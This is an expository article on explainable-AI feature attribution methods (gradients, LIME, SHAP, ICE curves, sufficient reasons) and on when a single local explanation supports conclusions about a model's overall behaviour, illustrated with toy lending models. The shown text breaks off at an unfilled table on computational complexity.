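# Whether feature importance for a single prediction can support conclusions about a model's overall behaviour

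## Local importance scores and claims about the whole model

Feature importance scores measure how much each input to a machine learning model matters to its output. They are used in explainable AI, the field that develops ways to understand models too complex to read directly. Many popular methods score one prediction at a time. For a refused loan application, a method might show that missed payments lowered the applicant's score and income raised it. People often then conclude something about the model in general, such as that the lender's model relies mainly on payment history. That conclusion needs a separate argument, which depends on what the scores measure and exactly what someone concludes from them.

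A trained model can be thought of as a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. A feature is a single piece of information the model uses, such as an income, a pixel or a word. A local explanation concerns a single input $x$. It is most commonly a list of local importances $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature, and a different input will generally have a different list.

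A toy model helps in checking what the methods return. Suppose a lender computes

$$f = 50 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{missed payments},$$

with income in thousands of dollars a year and higher scores favouring approval. Nobody needs an explanation method for this model, since the formula already shows everything it does.

### The gradient

The simplest local score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

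$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of $f$ to explain classifiers, with $f$ as the probability of the positive class. A positive derivative means that a small increase in the feature raises that probability, and the absolute value gives the strength of the effect. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to images. A linear image classifier has one weight per pixel, whose size is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network has no such weights, so Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. The absolute values of those weights, displayed as a picture, form a saliency map.

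In the toy model, the gradient is 0.5 for income and −2 for missed payments for every applicant. In a non-linear model, the gradient can vary between inputs, and it can be zero even when the output depends entirely on the feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input to $x$ and multiplies the result by the change in the feature's value.

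### LIME

LIME replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a linear model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by rewriting the input as a string of ones and zeros. For a text, each digit marks whether a word is present; for an image, whether a patch of similar pixels keeps its content or turns grey. LIME then switches off random subsets of words or patches, runs the original model on each altered copy $z$, and fits a linear function $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ of the digits $z'$ by minimising

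$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is a width, so copies close to the original input count most. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. The weights $w$ are the local importances.

The analyst therefore chooses what "near" means, and a different $\sigma$ can give different scores for the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where a linear fit can fail. The model may be highly nonlinear even close to the input, so that no linear function describes it well. The model may also respond to something the ones and zeros cannot express. For example, if it labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain why.

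### SHAP values and the baseline distribution

The SHAP value comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Let $v(S)$ stand for the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

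$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP value is thus a feature's average effect on the expected output over all orderings. The values for one input add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

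Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the features outside $S$ need replacement values. These come from the baseline distribution, a collection of inputs that is often the training data. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its average. Suppose an applicant to the toy lender earns 60 and has missed four payments, in a pool where the average income is 60 and the average number of missed payments is one. The applicant's score is 72, against an average of 78. Missed payments get a SHAP value of −6. Income gets 0 because this applicant's income is average, even though the model uses income for everybody. If the baseline were a poorer pool with an average income of 40, the same income would get +10.

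Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. But the proof assumes that a way of treating missing features has already been chosen, and most of the later argument has been about that choice.

### Interventional and observational SHAP

There are two standard ways to fill in the missing features:

$$v^{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v^{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

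where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. Interventional SHAP draws the missing values from their marginal distribution, which in the loan case means from applicants picked without regard to what is known about this one. Observational SHAP draws them only from applicants who share the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, note that the two versions agree only when the features are mutually independent, which features of real applicants rarely are.

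An example in Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much the observational and interventional versions of SHAP can differ. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so that the model ignores $x_2$. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Consider the input (1, 1). Under the observational version, knowing $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1. Averaged over the two orderings of the features, $x_2$ receives a SHAP value of ¼, the same as $x_1$. Under the interventional version, knowing $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output, so $x_2$ receives 0 and $x_1$ receives ½.

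Janzing and colleagues conclude on causal grounds that the interventional version is correct. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how they are causally related in the outside world, so the way to measure an input's effect is to set it without changing the others. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP observationally and used the interventional calculation as a convenient approximation.

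Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between observational and interventional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with the features the model uses. On a loan-default model, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset them to the average one at a time, up to ten. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one. Observational SHAP did better in a simulated drug-response problem, where the task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that drove the response.

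Interventional SHAP is better suited to conclusions about a model, because observational SHAP also reflects facts about the population. A lender worried that its model uses a proxy for an excluded characteristic might want those facts included, but that is a question about the model and the population together. A drawback of interventional SHAP is that its scores depend partly on how the model handles combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. It is more common in practice because the observational version requires sampling from conditional distributions, which is hard.

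Choices like these explain much of the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone generalising from a local score therefore first has to specify which score they are using.

### Global importance

Global importance is a single score for how much a model relies on a feature over a whole distribution of inputs. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) explains that each input can have its own local explanation, while a global explanation gives one list of scores for all inputs. An analyst can get that list by averaging local scores, or from methods such as permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE, which measure the model's performance over many inputs.

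Local and global importance scores can differ without either being wrong. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on points in a plane where the positive class fills a right-angled triangle. Both coordinates are equally important over the whole data set, but near either of the two shorter sides the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both contribute only along the hypotenuse and at the corners.

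### Five kinds of global claim

"The model relies on income" can mean several things. It helps to separate five kinds of claim about a model as a whole.

| Kind of claim | Said of a loan model | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Use | "It takes age into account." | Some two possible applicants differ only in age and get different scores. |
| Typical use | "It usually takes income into account." | For a large share of actual applicants, changing income alone changes the score noticeably. |
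| Ranking | "Missed payments matter more than income." | Missed payments have the higher global importance, on a stated measure. |
| Direction | "Higher income raises the score." | Raising income alone raises the score, whoever the applicant is. |
| Absence | "It never uses the postcode." | No two possible applicants who differ only in postcode get different scores. |

The easiest claim to establish is that a model uses a feature, since it takes only one pair of applicants who differ in that feature alone and get different scores. Such a pair also refutes the claim that the model ignores the feature. Pairs with matching scores can't prove that claim, however many there are, because the next pair might differ. The analyst would have to inspect the model's structure or prove something about it. Even then, the claim holds only over a stated set of inputs. A model could ignore the postcode for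 every applicant the lender has seen so far and still use it for the next one. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) accordingly defines a feature as safe to discard over a set if any two members of the set that agree on all the other features get the same output.

A claim that a model typically uses a feature is a claim about frequency, so it needs a representative sample of applicants and a threshold for what counts as noticeable use. A few striking cases are not enough, however carefully someone explains them.

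A ranking needs scores on a common scale as well as a sample. Gradients alone don't have a common scale because they depend on each feature's units. If the toy lender recorded income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the gradient for income would shrink from 0.5 to 0.0005, but the model would make the same decisions.

A strict claim about direction, such as that higher income always raises an applicant's score, is as hard to support as a claim that a feature has no effect, because one applicant whose score falls as income rises disproves it. Such reversals occur even in small problems. Baehrens and colleagues explained a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. One has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones, so whether a larger petal counts for or against *versicolor* depends on the flower. People who make claims about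 direction often mean only that the effect is positive on average, and whether local scores support that claim again depends on sampling.

### From single predictions to global charts

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, warned that features important to the model globally may be unimportant near a given input, and vice versa, and that one explanation is "not sufficient to evaluate and assess trust in the model as a whole". They proposed showing the user a small set of explained predictions, chosen by an algorithm so that together they cover the features that score highly across the data. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) still considered it unclear how an inspected input represents the model's general behaviour.

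Meanwhile, local scores had become fast to compute in bulk. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced an algorithm that calculates exact SHAP values for tree-based models, which are widely used for tabular data. For one of their data sets, covering 10,745 visits by kidney patients, they estimated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic explanations. With a score for every feature of every patient, they could build pictures of the whole model. They argued that these pictures keep detail that a single global number loses, such as a risk factor for death that affects few people but severely.

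The SHAP software made it easy to move from local to global importance. According to its *bar plot* documentation, passing the plotting function one row of SHAP values produces a local chart for that prediction, while passing it many rows produces a "global feature importance plot", in which each bar is a feature's mean absolute SHAP value. SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, presents the same calculation as a way to interpret a model globally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that SHAP was designed to explain individual inputs, but that scientists now routinely use these averages to sort and select features and to interpret the model. They note that this practice had spread without any theoretical guarantee.

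## Why a feature's importance changes from one input to another

Suppose a lender explains two refused applications and finds that income scored −8 in one and −1 in the other. The model may rely more on income for the first applicant, because models often treat different kinds of applicant differently. But the model may treat both applicants in exactly the same way, and the scores may differ because their incomes do. The scores may also reflect how the model treats other people in the baseline distribution, or they might change if the same software were run again. The conclusions the lender can draw about the model depend on which of these explains the difference.

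### Interactions, thresholds and curvature

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the values of the others. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced a plot that makes interactions visible. The analyst takes one input, varies one feature across its range while holding the others fixed, and records the prediction at each step. This gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, and the plot has one curve for every input in the data. Averaging the curves gives the partial dependence plot, an older tool.

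If the model is additive in feature $j$, so that $f(x) = g(x_j) + h(x_{\text{rest}})$, the curves of $f$ against $x_j$ for different values of the other features all have the same shape and differ only in height. Curves with different shapes therefore mean that the feature interacts with others. The gradient with respect to $x_j$ can also vary between inputs without any interaction, if $g$ is nonlinear.

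Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 data points from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

with all three features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for $X_2$ is −5 when $X_3$ is negative and +5 otherwise. They fitted a model made of boosted decision trees. Its partial dependence plot for $X_2$ was almost flat, as if the feature hardly mattered, while the individual curves rose or fell in roughly straight lines.

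The same model shows how a threshold affects local scores. $X_3$ matters only through its sign, and the interactions in the fitted model were concentrated where $X_3$ is within 0.025 of zero, a band that contains only 2.5% of inputs. For nearly all other inputs, a gradient would give $X_3$ an importance close to zero, even though $X_3$ determines whether $X_2$ raises or lowers the prediction.

Models of real data behaved similarly. One predicted depression scores after 15 weeks for 156 clinical trial patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Switching the treatment in the model's input did not change the predicted score on average, but it changed individual patients' predictions by between −3 and +3 points, a span of almost 20% of the range of scores in the trial. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug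 for unmarried ones. In a neural network that rated 5,000 Portuguese white wines, a higher pH raised the predicted rating of high-alcohol wines and lowered that of many weaker ones. Moving pH from its minimum to its maximum changed predictions by roughly 40% of the range of ratings. In a random forest for Boston house prices, older homes raised an area's predicted price if they had many rooms and lowered it if they had few, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices.

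These curves describe the fitted models, and the actual patients and wines may behave differently. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by hiding each real plot among 19 others made from data simulated without the interaction. The depression plot was easy to pick out, but the wine plot was much harder. A claim about the model needs no such test, because the curves come directly from its outputs. However, parts of the curves can cover combinations of values that never occur. For example, the network's predictions for low-alcohol wines turned upwards at high pH, where the data contained no such wines.

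A single score per feature hides most of this. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measures each feature's effect in two ways. The standalone effect is the change in output when the feature's value is put into a random row of background data, and the in-context effect is the change when a background value replaces it in the actual input. The difference between the two effects is due to interactions with other features. In a model of medical insurance data, smoking had a large standalone effect, and the interaction part changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. The paper also sorts features into categories such as "standalone", "amplified" by the other features or "reversed" by them. On eight real data sets, in 45–57% of pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values, the two features fell into different categories.

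### When the effect is constant but the score is not

A SHAP value can change between inputs even if the model applies the same rule to everybody. In a linear model such as the toy lender's, it is the feature's coefficient times the distance of its value from the average. The next table sets the applicant from the earlier example beside two others from the same pool, where the averages are an income of 60 and one missed payment:

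| Income | Missed payments | Model's score | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 72 | 0 | −6 |
| 100 | 1 | 98 | +20 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | −10 | +2 |

Missed payments are the most important feature for the first applicant, and income is for the other two. Income's importance score is zero for the first applicant, positive for the second and negative for the third, although its coefficient is 0.5 in every row. The third applicant's score for income is −10 because their income is below average and higher income raises the model's output. Somebody who saw only that explanation might think that higher income lowers the output, and somebody who saw only the first might conclude that the model doesn't use income.

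In any additive model, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, which changes between inputs only because $x_i$ does. Two applicants with the same income must therefore get the same SHAP value for income. If their exact interventional SHAP values differ against the same baseline, income must interact with at least one other feature in the model.

A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so gradients don't have this problem. LIME is closer to the gradient in this respect. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) cites a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to its partial derivatives. The proof also shows that an important feature's weight can vanish when the analyst changes one of LIME's settings.

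### A worked example with a switch

The next example has both an interaction and a baseline that affects the scores. The model has three features: $x_1$, $x_2$ and a switch $s$. It outputs $x_1$ when $s$ is 0 and $x_2$ when $s$ is 1. $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each equally likely to be −1 or +1, and $s$ is 1 for 10% of inputs. All three features are independent, so interventional and observational SHAP agree.

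Take an input with $s = 0$. The SHAP value averages over the orderings of the features, and in half of them $x_1$ comes before $s$. The switch is then still unknown and has a 90% chance of being 0, so learning $x_1$ moves the expected output by $0.9x_1$. In the other half $s$ comes first, and learning $x_1$ moves the expected output by the full $x_1$. The position of $x_2$ makes no difference. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore

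$$\tfrac12(0.9x_1) + \tfrac12(x_1) = 0.95x_1.$$

The same reasoning gives the other entries:

| Input | Feature | Effect before $s$ is known | Effect after $s$ is known | Absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0$ | $x_1$ | $0.9x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0.95 |
| $s=0$ | $x_2$ | $0.1x_2$ | 0 | 0.05 |
| $s=1$ | $x_1$ | $0.9x_1$ | 0 | 0.45 |
| $s=1$ | $x_2$ | $0.1x_2$ | $x_2$ | 0.55 |

The switch's value is the remainder, which is $0.05(x_1 - x_2)$ when $s$ is 0 and $0.45(x_2 - x_1)$ when $s$ is 1. For the input $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 1$, $s = 1$, the values for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $s$ are −0.45, 0.55 and 0.9. They add up to 1, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.

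When $s$ is 1, the model returns $x_2$, so changing $x_1$ alone cannot change the result. Yet $x_1$ gets a score of 0.45, close to the 0.55 for $x_2$. Its score comes from orderings in which $x_1$ is added before $s$, when the calculation mostly uses the model's other branch. In Oh's terms, $x_1$ has a standalone effect of size 0.9 and an in-context effect of 0, and in this model the SHAP value is halfway between them.

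The rare case is also easy to miss. If an analyst explains ten inputs chosen at random, the probability that none of them has $s = 1$ is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. It takes 29 inputs to bring that probability below 5%. An analyst who sees only inputs with $s = 0$ gets the same SHAP scores every time, 0.95 for $x_1$ and 0.05 for $x_2$, and this consistency makes the explanation look more general than it is. The gradients with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be 1 and 0 for these inputs, so they would not show that $x_2$ ever matters. SHAP gives $x_2$ a small score because it takes into account the model's behaviour on other inputs.

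### Credit for features the model ignores at an input

Amoukou and Brunel proved that the same thing happens in a whole class of models. They divide the space of inputs into boxes $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and let the model follow a different linear formula in each, with coefficient $a_{i,k}$ for feature $i$ in box $k$. The features are independent and the SHAP values are exact, so neither correlation nor sampling error can be responsible for the result. For a feature $l$ that plays no part in setting the borders of the boxes, their formula simplifies to

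$$\phi_l(x) = \bigl(x_l - \mathbb{E}[X_l]\bigr)\sum_{k=1}^{m} W_k(x)\,a_{l,k}.$$

The weight $W_k(x)$ is the probability of landing in box $k$ when some features keep their values from $x$ and the baseline supplies the rest, averaged over the orderings. The weights add up to 1. With only one box, the formula reduces to the one for a linear model. With several boxes, the SHAP value uses a weighted average of the feature's coefficients across them, including boxes the input isn't in. In the switch example, the weights at an input with $s = 1$ are 0.45 for the branch that returns $x_1$ and 0.55 for the branch that returns $x_2$.

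A feature can therefore have a coefficient of zero in the input's own box and still get a nonzero SHAP value. That value can even be larger in absolute value than those of the features the model is using. If the switch model returned $3x_1$ instead of $x_1$ when $s$ is 0, the absolute SHAP values at an input with $s = 1$ would be 1.35 for $x_1$ and 0.55 for $x_2$.

The theorem in *Regional Explanations* is narrower than the abstract, which describes the problem as giving importance to features that don't influence the output at all. Under the theorem, a feature is "globally irrelevant" if it doesn't help set the borders of the boxes, but such a feature can still have a nonzero coefficient in some other box. A feature with no role in the borders and a coefficient of zero in every box gets a SHAP value of exactly zero. Amoukou and Brunel add that many neural networks are also piecewise linear.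 The regions of these networks usually have slanted borders, so the theorem about boxes doesn't strictly cover them, though the cause of the problem is the same.

Whether this is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Amoukou and Brunel want a local score to identify the features that are active in the input's own region, and they propose a method, R-LOCO, that scores features region by region. A SHAP value instead describes how a feature contributed to the difference between a prediction and the average over the baseline. The model's other branches contribute to that average, so they affect the SHAP value.

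A model's behaviour far from an input can change the scores there by any amount. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier theorem that two piecewise linear models can behave identically around an input and still get arbitrarily different scores there from SHAP or Integrated Gradients. If the switch model returned $100x_2$ when $s$ is 1, its behaviour at $s = 0$ would be unchanged, but the absolute SHAP value of $x_2$ there would rise from 0.05 to 5, compared with 0.95 for $x_1$.

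Gajewski and colleagues propose replacing the baseline with small random changes to the input, and scoring a feature by how much the variance of the output falls when its value is fixed. For a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient times the variance of the random changes, which is the same for every input. Their method therefore removes the dependence on the feature's value and the influence of distant inputs. But the score no longer shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction, and the analyst has to choose how large the changes should be.

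Amoukou and Brunel tested LIME in an experiment but did not prove a theorem about it. Their model used one of two linear formulas, depending on the value of a sixth feature. For inputs where one formula applied, LIME gave non-zero weights to a feature that only the other formula uses. This is unsurprising because, on tabular data, LIME makes altered copies of the input by drawing each feature from that feature's overall distribution. The other formula therefore applies to many of the copies, and their influence depends on the width of the neighbourhood.

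The width LIME uses can affect the sign of a weight as well as its size. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on the German Credit data, which has 1,000 cases and 20 features, and computed LIME explanations with the standard width and with half that width. One in five weights had a different sign at the smaller width. Nobody knows the true local importances in such a model, so it isn't obvious how to decide which width was right.

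### Running the same explanation twice

Two LIME runs on the same prediction use different randomly altered copies of the input, so they can give different weights. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design for this reason. An earlier paper, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), cites tests by Lee and colleagues in which LIME coloured the patches of an image differently from one run to the next. Fixing the random seed would make the result repeatable but not more accurate.

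SHAP can have the same problem, because most software estimates SHAP values from samples. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular data sets. For each input, they measured how far down the ranking the features' scores stayed clearly separate across runs. With a random forest, SHAP's scores stayed separate further down the ranking than LIME's for every input on two of the data sets, where SHAP gave practically identical values each time. The gap was smaller on the heart disease data, where SHAP did at least as well as LIME for 74% of inputs and LIME did at least as well as SHAP for 36%.

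How much noise matters depends on the gap between the scores. Conti and colleagues work this out for two features whose scores vary normally between runs, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a difference of $\Delta$ between their means. On a scale from 0 (the two distributions coincide) to 1 (they don't overlap), the separation is

$$\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

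where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of two standard deviations gives about 0.81, and a gap of half a standard deviation gives only about 0.33. The order of two features with similar scores can therefore change between runs even when each score is fairly precise.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found much less stable results when they kept the trained model and the input fixed but drew a new set of 100 baseline rows for each run. For a neural network trained on a data set of 45,000 credit records, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. In one example from the smaller German Credit data, SHAP attributed a confident refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and attributed the same refusal to savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

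That example is unusual for German Credit. On that data set and a small diabetes one, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in 96–97% of runs, compared with 70.2% on the large credit data set. Some of the variation is not estimation error, because each new set of baseline rows defines a slightly different quantity. Hwang and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of changing those rows from other randomness in the software. They also found that the rankings changed while the vectors of scores stayed close together by ordinary distance, which fits the point about small gaps. Explanations of confident predictions also varied, and for several models on the large credit data set they varied more than those of uncertain predictions.

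A common remedy is to summarise the baseline data by a few representative points, found by clustering. This made the scores much more repeatable, but they were often further from those obtained with the full training data. For a decision tree on the large credit data set, the top three features differed from the full-data version by more than the study's threshold in 89% of explanations with the clustered baseline, compared with 6% with randomly drawn rows.

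### Small changes to the input

Explanations can also change when the input barely does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring this by searching near an input $x$ for the point $x'$ that changes the explanation most relative to the distance moved:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x}\; \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}.$$

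They first explained two classifiers on a simple data set with two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network, the explanations of some neighbouring inputs differed considerably. They then applied the measure to random forests on standard tabular data sets and to image classifiers. In one case, they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the two versions looked nearly identical. The network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but the saliency maps were very different.

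The search finds the worst case near each input, so it doesn't show what an ordinary small change would do. A random forest's output also changes in steps, and two very similar inputs can lie on opposite sides of a step. Some of the measured instability may therefore accurately reflect the model.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested random and deliberate changes to 512 photographs that an image network had classified correctly. They compared the 1,000 most important pixels before and after each change, using gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. Random noise alone reduced the average overlap to less than 30% with all three methods, without changing the predicted label. The noise left the overall shape of the importance maps largely intact, so a person looking at them would have noticed less change than one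 would expect from the overlap. Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the important region to a cloud above the truck, while the network still recognised the truck.

A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient of the model's output by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. For a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient stays the same. For a curved function with thousands of inputs, tiny changes to each input can add up to a large change in the gradient.

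Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of saliency maps to the network rather than to the explanation method. A saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, so the maps for a photograph and a slightly noisy copy can differ and both be correct. But a map that no longer holds for the noisy copy is poor evidence about how the network handles other photographs.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on a particular output, including erratic ones. But understanding the model and the subject it describes requires knowing which features the model uses consistently for similar inputs, and an explanation that shows this may have to be more stable than the model itself.

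Averaging over a neighbourhood limits how fast an explanation can change between inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this for a variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. For both methods, the rate of change is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the copies. Doubling the spread halves this limit, but the explanation then covers a wider area and is less specific to the exact input.

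*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME generally more stable than SHAP under small changes to the input. In one group of accurate models, the average sensitivity was 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method for estimating SHAP values. This seems to contradict the earlier tests with repeated runs, but the differences between inputs described above may help explain it. SHAP can give more repeatable results than LIME on a single input and still vary more between that input and similar ones.

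## What a single explanation can prove about the whole model

One pair of inputs can prove that a model uses a feature, but proving that it never uses the feature requires a result that holds for all inputs. Research on explanations with logical guarantees defines this difference precisely and shows when a single explanation is enough to prove use.

### Sufficient reasons and necessary features

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study classifiers whose features and output all take the value 0 or 1. A set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason for the prediction at $x$ if fixing those features at their values in $x$ guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the others take:

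$$f(x_S, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. At an input $x$, a feature is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason and redundant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is sufficient at every input.

Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, and ignores the postcode.

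| Job | Guarantor | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Necessary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approve | {job, guarantor} | Job, guarantor |
| Yes | No | Refuse | {guarantor} | Guarantor |
| No | Yes | Refuse | {job} | Job |
| No | No | Refuse | {job} and {guarantor} | None |

In the last row, the lack of a job is enough for a refusal, and so is the lack of a guarantor. Neither is necessary, because changing one leaves the other as a ground for refusal. An analyst who changed this applicant's features one at a time would see no effect from any of them, although the model uses two of them.

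Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary at an input exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction. If such a change is possible, no set of features that leaves it out can guarantee the prediction. Otherwise, all the other features together guarantee it. With 0/1 features, checking this takes one extra run of the model, and a changed prediction proves that the model uses the feature.

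A minimal sufficient reason also proves that the model uses every feature in it. Because the set is minimal, for any feature in it, some input matches $x$ on the rest of the set but gets a different prediction. Changing that feature to its value in $x$ makes the input match $x$ on the whole set, which guarantees the original prediction. The inputs before and after this change differ only in that feature, so the model's prediction depends on it.

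But the features left out of the explanation may matter just as much. For example, suppose a model with 20 features outputs 1 when at least ten of them are 1. If all 20 are 1, any ten form a minimal sufficient reason, so the same prediction has 184,756 equally good explanations, and two of them can have no feature in common. Bassan and colleagues use this kind of model to prove that the number of minimal sufficient reasons at one input can grow exponentially with the number of features.

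### Why absence is a claim about every input

A model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both global sufficient reasons, and the inputs $x$ and $z$ agree on the features the two sets share. A third input that copies $x$ on $S_1$ and $z$ on the rest of $S_2$ must get the same prediction as $x$, because it matches $x$ on $S_1$, and the same prediction as $z$, because it matches $z$ on $S_2$. So $x$ and $z$ get the same prediction, which means the shared features are sufficient on their own, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ cannot both be minimal unless they are the same set.

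This argument works only if the third input is possible. If two features are always equal and the model returns the first, either feature alone determines every prediction, so there are two minimal sets and no way to tell from realistic inputs which feature the model uses. Bassan and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing every combination of feature values.

Under that condition, they show that the unique minimal set contains exactly the features that are necessary at some input, and that all other features are redundant at every input. A single input where a feature is necessary therefore proves that the model uses it, but proving that the model doesn't use a feature requires showing that no such input exists. They connect this to work on fairness, in which a prediction is biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could alter it. One biased prediction is enough to make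 the classifier biased, so finding an unbiased prediction doesn't rule out bias in the classifier.

Contrastive reasons also connect local and global explanations. A contrastive reason at an input is a set of features that can change the prediction if their values change together. Every global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason at every input, because otherwise someone could change a prediction while holding the whole sufficient reason fixed. A set that overlaps with every set on a list is called a hitting set. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a model whose contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No feature appears in all three, but {2, 4} overlaps with each, so they identify it as the smallest global sufficient reason.

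The example illustrates hitting sets, but these three sets cannot be the full list for any real classifier. The minimal global sufficient reason is unique, yet {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also overlap with all three sets. A full list would also contain single features. If changing features 1 and 2 together alters a prediction, then changing them one at a time must alter it at one of the two steps, so either {1} or {2} must be on the list. With a full list, the smallest hitting set consists of every feature that can change some prediction by itself.

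### How hard the proof is to find

Bassan and colleagues also classify how much computation these questions need when the analyst can see the whole model:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
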